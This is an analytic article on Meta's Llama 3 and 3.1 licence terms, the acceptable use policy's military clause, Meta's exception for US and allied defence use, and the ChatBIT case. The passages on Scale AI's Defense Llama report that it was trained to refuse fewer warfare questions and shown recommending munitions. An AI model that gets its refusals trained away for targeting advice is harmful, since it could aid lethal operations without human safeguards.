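# Meta's Llama 3 License and Acceptable Use Policy, Including Its Military-Use Terms

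## What do the Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 licenses allow, and on what conditions?

Llama is a family of large language models, programs that learn to produce text by training on huge amounts of it. Meta, the company behind Facebook, develops the models and publishes their weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines and fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data to suit a particular task. A model whose weights anyone may download is called an open-weight model.

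Developers can download Llama and run it anywhere, even on a laptop, "all without sharing data with Meta", according to Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024). Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, a guide for developers, states that the company cannot see what goes into a downloaded model or what comes out of it. Meta therefore cannot watch what users do or technically cut off their access, as a company can when it keeps its weights private and sells access over the internet. Nothing in the downloaded file enforces Meta's conditions either, so the company has to rely on the law. It owns rights in the model, permits others to use it on certain conditions, and can withdraw the permission or sue if someone breaks them.

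Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) presented the first version on February 24, 2023 as a model for researchers, and AIwire (2023) reported that its license ruled out commercial use and that Meta would grant access case by case. Llama 2, released on July 18, 2023, came with the Llama Community License, which Meta wrote and which allows commercial use. Meta has issued a separate edition of that license for each version since, so Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 have separate licenses. Llama 3 came out on April 18, 2024 with models of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (roughly, individual weights) (Meta, 2024). Llama 3.1 followed on July 23, 2024 and added a model with 405 billion.

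### The April 2024 license

According to the European Open Source AI Index, Meta gave the Llama 3 weights only to people who requested access and signed a consent form. The license also applies to the many people who get a model secondhand. Under the agreement that developers pass along with their Llama 3 derivatives, "using or distributing any portion" of the materials counts as acceptance, even if the user never clicked a button (Meta, 2024).

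Meta gives the licensee a worldwide, royalty-free right to use, copy, distribute and modify the "Llama Materials", meaning the model, its code and its documentation, and to create derivative works from them. The right is non-exclusive, so Meta can give the same right to others, and non-transferable, so the licensee cannot sell it to another company.

Most of the conditions concern distribution. A licensee who distributes Llama 3 or a derivative, or offers a product or service that uses it, must supply a copy of the agreement with any Llama Materials and "prominently display" the words "Built with Meta Llama 3". The words can appear on a related website, user interface, blog post or about page, or in the product documentation. Copies of the materials must also include a text file named "Notice" with Meta's copyright line. Anyone who uses Llama 3 to create, train, fine-tune or otherwise improve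 an AI model and then releases that model must begin its name with "Llama 3". For example, a startup that fine-tunes Llama 3 on case law could release the result as "Llama 3 Counsel", but not as "Counsel" or "Counsel Llama 3".

"Prominently" is vague, but Meta's FAQ gives examples for later versions, which use the same word. An about page is good enough if it mentions Llama in its first few sentences about a new tool, and so is a blog post that mentions Llama in its title or subtitle. A four-page article with the credit on the last page or in a footnote is not. In practice, the credit can be less conspicuous. CrowdStrike's *Legal Notices*, a page in the security company's product documentation, shows "Built with Llama" at the top of an entry under third-party licenses. The license permits the credit in documentation, but Meta's examples suggest a more visible place than a page of legal notices.

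Two further conditions apply whether or not the licensee distributes anything. The licensee must obey applicable law, including trade rules, and Meta's acceptable use policy, a list of prohibited uses that forms part of the contract. The licensee also may not use Llama 3 or its outputs to improve any large language model other than Llama 3 and its derivatives. This clause prohibits rivals and hobbyists alike from using Llama to write training data for a competing model.

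The rest of the agreement divides up ownership and risk:

- Licensees own the modifications and derivative works that they make, subject to Meta's ownership of the underlying model.
- A licensee who sues anyone at all, not just Meta, on the ground that Llama 3 or its outputs infringe the licensee's own intellectual property loses the license on the day of filing. A counterclaim has the same effect.
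- Meta provides the model "as is", without warranties, and excludes its own liability for lost profits and for indirect damages.
- If a third party brings a claim against Meta over a licensee's use or distribution of Llama, the licensee must indemnify Meta, which means covering its costs.
- Meta may terminate for breach of any term. The agreement includes no warning period and no chance to repair the breach first. The licensee must then stop using the Llama Materials and delete them.
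- California law governs the contract, and California courts have exclusive jurisdiction.

The clauses on warranty, liability and governing law expressly survive termination, but the indemnity is not listed with them. A court might have to decide whether a former licensee still has to indemnify Meta.

The April 2024 Llama 3 license took nearly all its terms from the Llama 2 agreement, which Meta (2023) had issued nine months earlier, but it was stricter on attribution. Both contain the ban on improving other models, the "Notice" file, the lawsuit clause, the indemnity, and the termination and California terms. For Llama 3, Meta added the "Built with" display and the naming rule. The Llama 2 agreement had granted no right to use Meta's trademarks, so Meta also added a trademark license that only lets licensees use "Llama 3" as the naming rule requires. Llama 2 licensees had to provide the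 agreement along with the model or a derivative, and Meta extended this requirement to products and services that use the model.

### The 700 million rule

A licensee needs a separate license from Meta if, on the release date of the Llama version, its products and services and those of its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly active users "in the preceding calendar month". Meta may grant or refuse this license at its sole discretion, and the licensee has no rights under the agreement until Meta grants it. The count includes users of products and services that don't use Llama. The agreement doesn't define "affiliates". Meta's FAQ gives users of an internet service and customers for software or hardware as examples of who counts.

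Whether a company needs Meta's permission to use Llama 3 depends on how many monthly users it had in March 2024. Suppose a company had 650 million that month and grew to 800 million in 2025. It was under the threshold in March 2024, so it may keep using Llama 3 without asking Meta, however large it becomes. A company that had 720 million users in March 2024 and later shrank to 300 million still needs permission. For Llama 3.1, the relevant month is June 2024. If Meta releases a new version while the first company has 800 million users, that company needs permission for the new version but keeps its rights to Llama 3.

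Robison (2023), in *Meta's new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print*, read the identical clause in the Llama 2 license the same way, as a test of the month before release. Robison pointed to Snapchat, which then had 750 million users, and TikTok, which one forecaster expected to reach 834 million that year. Rajesh Kandaswamy, a Gartner analyst, told Robison that the clause looked like a way to keep Meta's big competitors from benefiting from its work. The fixed date fits that reading fairly well, since it excludes companies that were already giants but not startups that might become giants later. The rule does not apply to a company that receives Llama from another licensee as part of a finished product for end users, so even a firm with a billion users could buy an office assistant that includes Llama.

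ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms, has published two inaccurate versions of this rule. Its *700 Million MAU Threshold for Separate License* omits the release date and counts users "in the prior calendar month". Under that rolling test, the company in the example would have lost its rights to Llama 3 on passing 700 million users. ConductAtlas' *700 Million MAU Commercial Threshold* includes the release date but counts only users of products built with Llama. That version would make little sense, because hardly anyone could have had a product built on Llama 3 in the month before Llama 3 came out. Neither version matches Meta's text, and they contradict each other even though both pages cite the same capture of the same document from May 11, 2026. By the autumn of 2026, ConductAtlas' *Llama Community License Agreement* carried a notice that a model had generated its summary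 and no person had read it, and the service had withheld some clauses it had previously published.

Meta's own pages support the fixed date. Its Llama 3 page on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, has the release-date wording. So does the *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024), as posted on Meta's developer site in August 2026. Meta edited the Llama 3 license page that month, but ConductAtlas' *Llama Community License Agreement* (2026) recorded only new web addresses and no change to the terms.

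### What changed in July 2024

Three months after releasing Llama 3, Meta rewrote the license terms that matter most to model developers. The table compares the three editions.

| Term | Llama 2 (July 2023) | Llama 3 (April 2024) | Llama 3.1 (July 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using outputs to improve other language models | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Required display | None | "Built with Meta Llama 3" | "Built with Llama" |
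| Products that need the display | None | Those that use Llama | Those that contain Llama |
| Required start of a model's name | None | "Llama 3" | "Llama" |
| Models that the naming rule covers | None | Those made using Llama | Those made using Llama or its outputs |
| Month that counts for the 700 million rule | June 2023 | March 2024 | June 2024 |

The first row matters most. Model builders often have a strong model write examples and then train another model on them. This is called synthetic data generation, or distillation when the aim is to pass a large model's abilities to a smaller one. Meta was promoting its largest model yet for this purpose, which the old ban would have conflicted with. The ban may have had little effect in practice. Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, welcomed its removal in *Introducing Llama 3.1* and said researchers had mostly been ignoring it.

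Meta lifted the ban but extended the naming rule in exchange. The April license applies the rule to models made with the Llama Materials. The July license, which Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* reproduces in full, also applies it to models made with "any outputs or results" of those materials.

*Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms*, by Kyle Mitchell, describes the change from "uses" to "contains" as tightening up the language on when the branding duties apply. A website that sends its visitors' questions to a Llama model on a cloud provider's servers clearly uses Llama, but it is harder to argue that the website contains it. In its FAQ, however, Meta refers to products "built on" Llama as well as products that incorporate it, so a cautious developer would probably show the credit in either case. Mitchell also noticed that Meta had dropped its own name from the brand throughout, and guessed that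 it wanted Llama to look more like a community project than one vendor's product.

The Llama 3.1 license allows a developer to train a new language model from scratch on, for example, several million questions and answers written by Llama 3.1 405B. The new model's name must begin with "Llama" only if the developer releases it. Meta's FAQ gives a nearly identical example, in which the model is called "Llama Xxxx". According to the FAQ, this model does not need the "Built with Llama" display, since it might not contain any part of Llama.

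The April license never applied to the 405B model, which Meta had not yet released, but the same developer could have tried the project in May 2024 with Llama 3 70B. The license forbade it, even with attribution. Meta could have terminated the license and required the developer to delete Llama 3. The deletion duty covers only the Llama Materials, though, so Meta would presumably have had to sue over the new model. The developer could lawfully have used the output to improve Llama 3 itself, for instance by fine-tuning the 8B model on text from the 70B model, and released the result under a name that began with "Llama 3".

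The April clause bans improving any other "large language model", which does not include an image generator. Meta's FAQ describes the Llama 2 and Llama 3 licenses more broadly than the contract's wording, as restricting the use of outputs to train another AI model, "LLM or otherwise".

In *llama3.1 license restrictions*, a post on Meta's Hugging Face page, a developer named Araki objected to the July naming rule. In Araki's example, someone fine-tunes Llama 3.1 to correct grammar, runs a dataset through it, and trains an unrelated model on the corrected text. That model's name must then start with "Llama", even if Llama changed only a few commas. This seems to be a correct reading of the license, because the rule sets no minimum for how much Llama must have contributed. Araki also worries that a YouTube video would need the "Built with Llama" label if Llama wrote its description, but admits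 that this may be a misreading. It probably is, because the label is required on products that contain the Llama Materials, and the license's definition of those covers the model and its documentation but not generated text.

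## What does the acceptable use policy forbid, and how did Meta come to permit US military use?

Anyone who breaks the acceptable use policy also breaches the Llama license. Licensees promise not to use the model for the forbidden purposes, and not to "allow others to use" it for them either. Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* sorts those purposes into four groups:

- Breaking the law or violating other people's rights. Examples include terrorism, child exploitation, harassment, malware, discrimination in hiring or lending, practicing law or medicine without a license, and collecting health data without the consent that the law requires.
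- Activities that could kill or injure people. Besides military uses, Meta lists guns and illegal weapons, illegal drugs, self-harm, incitement to violence, and the operation of critical infrastructure, transportation technologies or heavy machinery.
- Intentional deception, such as fraud, disinformation, defamation, spam, fake reviews, impersonation without consent, and passing off Llama's output as human work.
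- Failing to tell end users about known dangers of the licensee's AI system.

Most of the first group is illegal anyway, so the policy mainly gives Meta grounds to end the license. The policy matters more where it forbids something lawful. Meta's FAQ gives the example of a company that manages the electric grid for the City of Burlington and is considering using Llama to help. Meta says the policy forbids this because the grid is critical infrastructure, its term for whatever governments consider essential to society and the economy, including highways, bridges, tunnels and utilities. The ban applies only to operating the infrastructure. A firm that Germany has registered as an operator of critical infrastructure may still use Llama for unrelated work, presumably including drafting job advertisements.

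The FAQ is less helpful on disinformation. Meta defines it as false or misleading information that "is intended to (or does) mislead or deceive". An honest mistake that misleads readers fits this definition, but the heading that disinformation is listed under covers only intentional deception. Meta does not explain whether the heading limits the items beneath it. The same uncertainty applies to the military clause.

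### How the list changed between versions

Meta did not expand the prohibited uses for Llama 3, though it is commonly claimed to have done so. Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* has the same four groups and the same military clause, word for word. The lists differ only in the model's name and a numbering mistake that Meta later corrected. The list also stayed the same for Llama 3.1, even though Meta rewrote important parts of the license for that release. Diffchecker's *llama 3.1 AUP*, which compares the Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 policies, shows differences only in names, links and the lines on where to report problems.

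The additions came with Llama 3.2 in September 2024. In Meta's *Llama 3.2 Acceptable Use Policy*, a new item forbids users to "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures". Meta also extended the military clause to materials and activities subject to two US laws, the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989 and the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1997. A fifth group of prohibitions bars licensees from using Llama with other companies' software designed to generate unlawful content, or presenting such software's output as associated with Meta. Meta reworded the item on personal data to mention people's identity. It also withheld the license for multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people and companies based in the European Union. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) kept all these changes.

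### Does the military clause ban all military use?

The military clause, item 2(a), covers "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" in the Llama 3 version, along with materials and activities subject to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the US rules on exporting weapons and military technology. The heading above it covers activities that "present a risk of death or bodily harm to individuals" and introduces the list with the words "including use of Meta Llama 3 related to the following".

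On a broad reading, the list defines what Meta counts as dangerous, so anything related to the military is forbidden, even planning army canteen menus. On a narrow reading, the list only gives examples of areas where danger is likely, and a licensee breaches the policy only if the particular activity puts someone at risk. Planning the menus would then be allowed, but planning a missile strike would not.

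The Burlington example favors the broad reading. Critical infrastructure is under the same heading as the military clause, and Meta treats running the grid as forbidden whether or not Llama's part in it would endanger anyone. The infrastructure item is limited to "operation", which leaves room for office work, but the military clause has no such limit.

The broad reading is probably the better one, though the text doesn't settle the question. A lawyer could defend the narrow reading by arguing that the heading must mean something, and that a court applying California law can resolve any remaining ambiguity against Meta, which drafted the contract. But the heading has a purpose on the broad reading too, because it covers dangerous activities that Meta did not list.

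Meta has publicly praised two projects that the broad reading appears to forbid, and the narrow reading might allow only one of them. Clegg writes in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that Oracle is using Llama to synthesize aircraft maintenance documents, so that technicians can find faults faster and return "critical aircraft" to service. If these are military aircraft, as the context suggests, the broad reading forbids the project. The narrow reading might allow it, since summarizing a repair manual isn't dangerous in itself, although a wrong summary could cause a crash and a repaired bomber could be used in further attacks. Scale AI, a company that prepares training data and builds AI tools for the military, is fine-tuning Llama for planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities. Both readings forbid this work, because the heading itself prohibits assisting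 in the planning of activities that could kill people, so Meta had to make an exception to permit it.

### The announcement of November 4, 2024

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced that permission three days after Reuters reported on ChatBIT, a model that researchers linked to China's military had built on an older Llama. Meta was making Llama available to US government agencies, including those working on defense and national security, and to the private companies that support them. Clegg named 14 partners:

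- the weapons makers Anduril and Lockheed Martin
- the contractors and consultants Accenture Federal Services, Booz Allen, Deloitte and Leidos
- the cloud, data and software companies Amazon Web Services, Databricks, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle, Palantir, Scale AI and Snowflake

Not all of their projects involved combat. Lockheed Martin was using Llama to write code, analyze data and improve business processes. Amazon and Microsoft were hosting the models on secure clouds for sensitive government data, while IBM was bringing them to national security agencies' own data centers. Deloitte's work was for agencies and nonprofits in fields such as education and energy.

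Clegg's post never mentions the acceptable use policy, but Bloomberg Law's *Meta Opens Llama AI Models to US Defense Agencies, Contractors* (2024) pointed out that the policy forbids military projects. The fuller version of that report carried by NDTV and the report in Deccan Herald both described the permission as an exception for US defense agencies and their contractors.

Scale AI introduced Defense Llama on the same day. The company's *Defense Llama* (2024) describes the product as a version of Llama 3 for "planning military or intelligence operations and understanding adversary vulnerabilities", available only in controlled US government environments. Scale AI trained it on military doctrine, international humanitarian law and policies chosen to match the Defense Department's rules for armed conflict.

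Dan Tadross, who ran Scale AI's federal work, explained the extra training in DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024). Commercial models refuse many questions about warfare, even on secure military networks, and an officer in the middle of an exercise does not want to hear "You should seek a diplomatic solution". Scale AI therefore trained the model to refuse less and to write in the style of an intelligence report. In a demonstration, Tadross asked which munition to use against a hardened structure near a civilian facility. Defense Llama gave a long answer that covered factors such as the target's hardness and its distance from civilians, while another company's model apologized and declined to answer.

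Training away refusals might itself break the newer policies. The Llama 3 policy, which applied to Scale AI's model, does not forbid removing safety measures, but the Llama 3.2 policy does. To repeat the project with a newer Llama, Scale AI would probably need Meta's permission both for removing safety measures and for military use.

The timing also suggests that Meta had permitted some military use before it told the public. On the day of the announcement, Tadross told DefenseScoop that people in combatant commands, the military's main operational headquarters, were already using Defense Llama on certain networks. Scale AI had therefore almost certainly built and deployed it before that day. It probably did so with Meta's permission rather than in breach of the policy, because it called the product a collaboration with Meta and defense experts, and its announcement carried an endorsement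 from David Wehner, Meta's chief strategy officer. Clegg also wrote that Meta was pleased to "confirm" the arrangement, which suggests that it was not entirely new.

### Which other governments gained access?

Meta soon extended the exception to four other countries, not including Israel. A Meta spokesperson confirmed that similar agencies and contractors in the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand would also get Llama, NDTV reported. These countries and the United States form the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing partnership.

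In September 2025, Meta extended the permission to France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced the extension in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*. He wrote that Meta was proceeding "step-by-step" and would consider more countries in consultation with the US government. His list of partners had grown to 19 named companies, including Google Cloud and C3 AI. He did not explain whether a French or German defense contractor could also use the multimodal models that Meta withholds from EU companies.

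Also that month, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the US government, announced an arrangement to make it easier for every federal department to adopt Llama. The models are free, so GSA's role was to check that Llama met federal requirements so that each agency would not have to negotiate separately. Its announcement does not mention the acceptable use policy or any limits on use.

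Meta was less prominent in the Pentagon's largest AI deals of 2026. On May 1 the Pentagon named eight companies that had agreed to deploy AI on its classified networks, according to Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026). Meta was not among them, although its partners Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle were. Llama may still have been on those networks, because a contractor can install an open-weight model without Meta signing anything. Five days later, Bloomberg Government's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026) reported that Scale AI had won a contract five times the size of its September 2025 deal. The work involves sifting data and assisting decisions, which is close to what Scale AI advertises for its Llama-based tools. Scale AI's *Fine-Tuned LLMs for Defense* offers models built on Llama 3 for planning operations and "Target Analysis".

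Military users need no exception to use Muse Glimmer, one of Meta's newer models. Meta released it on August 10, 2026 under Apache 2.0, a standard open source license that contains no list of forbidden uses (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026). In October, Meta released the weights of a much larger model, Muse Spark Open, but attached conditions, according to the headline of Chen's report, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (2026).

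### What form does the exception take?

Meta never wrote the exception into the policy, so the ban still applies to everyone Meta has not exempted. In August 2026, the Llama 3 military clause was still on Meta's website, unchanged and with no mention of the United States or its allies. Meta also kept the ban in the Llama 4 policy, which it published five months after Clegg's announcement. The Intercept (2024) wrote that Llama's terms had "previously prohibited military uses", which wrongly suggests that Meta had removed the clause.

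Because Meta owns the rights in Llama, it can permit uses that its policy prohibits. The public license sets the terms for people who have made no other arrangement with Meta. According to Meta's FAQ, a government agency or government partner that wants to use Llama for a prohibited purpose can write to the company, which will consider the request "on a case-by-case basis".

Meta appears to have published no terms for the exception and no limits on weapons use. Several practical questions therefore have no public answer:

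- A small drone company that supplies the US Army, but is not one of Meta's named partners, cannot tell whether Clegg's announcement covers it. If Meta objected, the company could argue that the announcement had waived the clause, but written permission would be much safer.
- Meta has not explained whether the exception lifts only the military clause. Separate items forbid malware, disinformation and weapon development, and armed forces might want Llama for all three.
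- The clause also covers nuclear uses and espionage. Scale AI advertises its model for intelligence operations, so Meta has evidently relaxed the espionage part to some degree. Neither Clegg nor Kaplan wrote anything about nuclear weapons.
- Meta has not explained whether it can withdraw the permission, or what an agency would then have to do with systems that already depend on Llama.

Private agreements may answer some of these questions, but publicly Meta has offered only the principle that countries are responsible for using AI ethically and in accordance with international law. Clegg and Kaplan both wrote this, and both cited the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a nonbinding statement that the United States and many allies have endorsed. NDTV reported that Meta will have no say in how US agencies or their contractors use Llama.

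### The arguments for and against

Meta's case is partly practical. Clegg wrote that language models can help with logistics, tracing terrorist financing and defending computer networks. Kaplan added that open weights suit secret work particularly well, because an agency can run Llama on its own secure systems, fine-tune it on classified data and install it on devices in the field, all without sending data to an AI company. This is a good argument for letting governments use open-weight models, although it applies to other companies' open models too.

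Clegg's larger argument is about competition with China. He expected one open standard for AI to emerge worldwide, as Linux and Android did for other kinds of software, and argued that democracies would be better off if that standard were American. This is a reason to want Llama widely used, but not a reason for soldiers in particular to use it. Meta also had its own interests. The week before, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had told investors about efforts to bring Llama into more federal agencies, according to NDTV. Deccan Herald cited two people with knowledge of the company who said its executives feared harsh regulation of open-source AI, which would give Meta a reason to show governments that open models are useful to them.

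Zena Assaad, an engineering lecturer at the Australian National University, criticized the exception in *Meta now allows military agencies to access its AI software* (2024), arguing that it appeared to contravene Meta's own policy. This is doubtful as a legal claim, since Meta can license its model to whomever it likes, but it is stronger as a criticism of Meta's consistency. Meta had publicly listed military use with terrorism and human trafficking among prohibited uses, then supported it for chosen governments without explaining what had changed.

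Assaad also worried that people who use Meta's AI features on Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp may unknowingly contribute to military programs, because the models "are designed to improve over time" through feedback from users. But the weights of a downloaded copy of Llama stay fixed until someone trains it further, so a chat on Instagram cannot change the copy on an army server. Users' data could still reach a later version if Meta trained on it, and Assaad was right that Meta had disclosed little about its training data. The concern applies more directly to outside developers, whose contributions Clegg cited as a benefit of open source, because someone who improved Llama for a hospital might object to helping an air force.

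Assaad argues that open tools pose a security risk because anyone can study how they work, including an adversary looking for weaknesses. This seems right. An adversary could test prompts on its own copy of Llama 3 until it found some that produce bad answers, and a few might also work on Defense Llama. But the adversary would not have Scale AI's version, and the military avoids the risk of sending its secrets to an outside provider.

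Defense Llama's advertising also raised doubts about whether the model was any good at the work. In an image on Scale AI's website, a user asked which guided bombs an F-35B could use to destroy a reinforced concrete building while limiting collateral damage, and the model recommended three, weighing 500 to 2,000 pounds. Weapons experts told The Intercept that the answer was useless. Trevor Ball, a former US Army bomb disposal technician, found errors, including a 500-pound penetrating bomb that does not exist in the US arsenal. Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force targeting officer, objected that limiting civilian harm depends on far more than the choice of bomb. Jessica Dorsey, a law professor at Utrecht University, thought that relying on such advice would bypass military planners' legal obligations.

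Scale AI replied that the image was only marketing and did not represent what the deployed model produces, and it added the caption "for demo purposes only". The image is therefore little evidence of how Defense Llama really performs. But it does show that Scale AI was advertising the model for choosing bombs, which is a clear case of the "risk of death or bodily harm" in the policy. Meta declined to comment.

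Other AI companies have tried to keep some control over military use. According to Fudan University, Google's classified agreement with the Pentagon reportedly includes language against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human control, but Google cannot veto lawful operations. Unlike Meta, Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and in March 2026 the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk.

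## What did the Chinese military model ChatBIT show about enforcing the ban?

In June 2024, six Chinese researchers published a paper about ChatBIT, a chatbot they had made by fine-tuning a Llama model with 13 billion parameters to answer military questions. Two worked at institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. The other four worked at the Beijing Institute of Technology and Minzu University. On November 1, 2024, Pomfret and Pang brought the project to international attention in a Reuters report, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*. Cheung (2024) analyzed it the same day in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, written for the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington.

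ChatBIT was designed to help with open-source intelligence, which is intelligence from public sources such as news reports and websites. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) write in *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* that existing language models make up too many facts for this work. They therefore collected about 100,000 dialogue records online, fine-tuned Llama on them, and compared the result with Vicuna-13B, a chatbot that other developers had built on a Llama model of the same size.

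ChatBIT beat Vicuna by 2.4 points on a measure called BLEU and by 1.6 to 3.2 points on three versions of another called ROUGE. Both measures count the words and phrases that an answer shares with a reference answer. A false answer can share most of its words with the reference, so a high score doesn't prove that an answer is true. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless concluded that ChatBIT gives more accurate and reliable information. They also offered examples, which Cheung describes. When asked about the US Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT gave a full and correct answer, while Vicuna gave a wrong one. But the developers chose these examples, and nobody outside the team appears to have tested the model.

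There is also no evidence that the PLA has deployed ChatBIT. According to Pomfret and Pang, the researchers did not say whether it was in service, only that they would explore using it for strategic planning, training simulations and command decisions.

Some reports made the model sound more impressive. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta’s open-source Llama model* put ChatBIT at around 90% of OpenAI's performance, but that figure describes Vicuna, which, in Cheung's words, "allegedly achieved roughly 90 percent of GPT-4's performance". A model that beats Vicuna on military questions could still be much worse at everything else.

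ChatBIT was one of several such projects. Cheung found that researchers at two Chinese state-owned defense companies, AVIC and NORINCO, had worked with Llama 2 on radar jamming and battle simulations, and that others had studied Llama for police work.

### Which Llama did the researchers use?

Pomfret and Pang identified the base model as Llama 2 13B and wrote that Meta had released it in February 2023. Both cannot be right, because Meta released the first Llama that month and Llama 2 in July. Reuters seems to have corrected the error in stages. The copy of its report in The Japan Times has "an earlier Llama 2 13B" and no date, while the copy in Pakistan Today has "an earlier Llama 13B". By then, Nover had repeated both the name and the date in *Meta's AI is being used by Chinese military researchers*, and RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* still named Llama 2 in July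 2025. Cheung also named Llama 2, but described a model that Meta had introduced in a February 2023 paper, which can only be the first Llama.

ChatBIT was almost certainly a version of Llama 1. In the abstract of the original paper, Zhang and colleagues call the base model "LLaMA-13B", with the capitalization Meta used for the first version and dropped for Llama 2. Haver (2025), in *Artificial Eyes*, a report for the security company Recorded Future, also names Llama 13B.

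The Llama 3 terms never applied to ChatBIT, and the Llama 2 terms probably didn't either. Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement*, which covered the first version of Llama, allows only noncommercial research and forbids use for "military purposes". This wording is simpler than the military clause in the later policies, which sits under a heading about death or injury that leaves room for argument. If the license bound the researchers, ChatBIT clearly breached it.

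The AVIC project is a better test of the later clause, because the Llama 2 policy contains the same clause as the Llama 3 policy. The project's researchers used Llama 2 to train jamming strategies for air combat, which the clause forbids whether it is read broadly or narrowly.

### How did Meta respond?

Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use of its models by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". She cited the wrong document for Llama 1, whose license does not mention an acceptable use policy. That license has its own list of forbidden uses, and PLA use was still unauthorized under it.

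Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, doubted that the researchers had achieved much. She called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens, or fragments of text, that go into most models. This comparison is a little unfair, because a developer needs that much text to train a model from scratch, which Meta had already done. Fine-tuning takes far less, so people without Meta's resources can do it. But Pineau's doubt is reasonable on other grounds, since the only gain the researchers measured was a few points of word overlap.

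In Pakistan Today's version of the Reuters report, a Meta spokesperson added that the alleged role of "a single, and outdated, version" of an American model was irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI. Llama 1 was outdated by then, but other Chinese defense researchers had moved on to Llama 2. The spokesperson was also disputing how much the breach mattered, which doesn't settle whether Meta could have prevented it.

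Nover wrote that Meta had taken "unspecified action against the developers". This is probably a misreading, because Reuters reported only that Meta said it took measures to prevent misuse. No lawsuit or other action against the ChatBIT team seems to have become public. A lawsuit would have been unusual in the industry. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2025) knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its rules on responsible use, even where the evidence of misuse was clear.

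### Why is the ban so hard to enforce?

Meta cannot see what people do with a downloaded model, so it depends on journalists, researchers and members of the public to discover breaches, which they can report by email. The ChatBIT researchers published their work under their own names, yet months passed before Reuters reported it. Meta would be much less likely to discover a project that a military kept secret.

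Ending the license then achieves little. The Llama 1 license terminates automatically on any breach, so the researchers' military use of the model ended any rights they had, but their copy kept working. The later licenses require former licensees to delete the model, but Meta has no way to check, and anyone who did delete it could easily find another copy.

In March 2023, Meta began sending takedown requests under US copyright law to sites that hosted unofficial copies of Llama 1. According to Henderson and Lemley, it gave up as the copies multiplied and people contested the requests. Hugging Face's *llama-7b* page hosts an unofficial copy of a smaller Llama 1 model. According to the page, people should use the copy only if Meta has granted them access. It had 193,615 downloads in a single month.

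Meta's remaining option is a lawsuit. The Llama 1 license sends disputes to courts in San Mateo County, California, and the later licenses also specify California. A Chinese military institute could claim immunity as part of a foreign state, or not appear in court. If Meta won anyway, it would need a court with power over the institute or its assets to enforce the judgment, and a Chinese court is unlikely to order the PLA to delete a chatbot. Meta would also struggle to calculate its losses, since it gives the model away.

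Meta might lose even against a defendant in California. Its licenses assume that it owns a copyright in the weights, but Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, think that probably nobody does. US copyright protects the work of human authors, but an automated training process sets the billions of numbers in a model. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and the weights are arguably a procedure for turning an input into an output. If they are right, people don't need Meta's permission to copy Llama, and Meta gains nothing by withdrawing it.

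Meta could sue for breach of contract instead, but a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Anyone who clicked "I Accept" on Meta's form agreed. Meta's licenses also treat using the model as agreement, but someone who got the weights from a colleague or an unofficial site may not have agreed to anything. Nobody outside the ChatBIT team seems to know how the team got its copy.

A defendant who did agree to the license could still argue preemption, the doctrine that federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that amount to copyright claims. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California rejected the social network X's claims on this ground against a company that had copied and sold public data from its site, objecting that X would create "its own private copyright system". Other US courts enforce such contracts more readily. Henderson and Lemley expect rules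 on responsible use to fare better than bans on building rival models, especially if the rules are specific and have little to do with copying. The military clause would presumably be among the stronger ones, because it restricts how people use Llama rather than whether they may copy it.

Meta also has reason to avoid the test because losing a lawsuit over Llama on preemption grounds could weaken its case against companies that scrape its sites (collect their content automatically). It has repeatedly tried to block such scraping. Henderson and Lemley point out that AI companies, which scrape the web themselves, make unsympathetic plaintiffs, and that a lawsuit could lead a judge to expand preemption.

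### Whom does the ban restrain?

Cheung calls Llama's restrictions "paper tigers", which is hard to dispute as a description of their effect on the PLA. Chinese military researchers had little to fear from Meta, so they ignored them.

Most companies have more to lose. Henderson and Lemley, despite their doubts about the law, note that corporate users may obey such terms to avoid a long and expensive lawsuit, even if they would probably win. They have also seen AI companies threaten to enforce their terms. A weapons maker like Lockheed Martin has assets in the United States, lawyers who read licenses, and a reputation with its customers. Meta's exception for US defense agencies and their contractors is some evidence that the ban mattered to them, because companies that felt free to ignore it would have had little use for permission.

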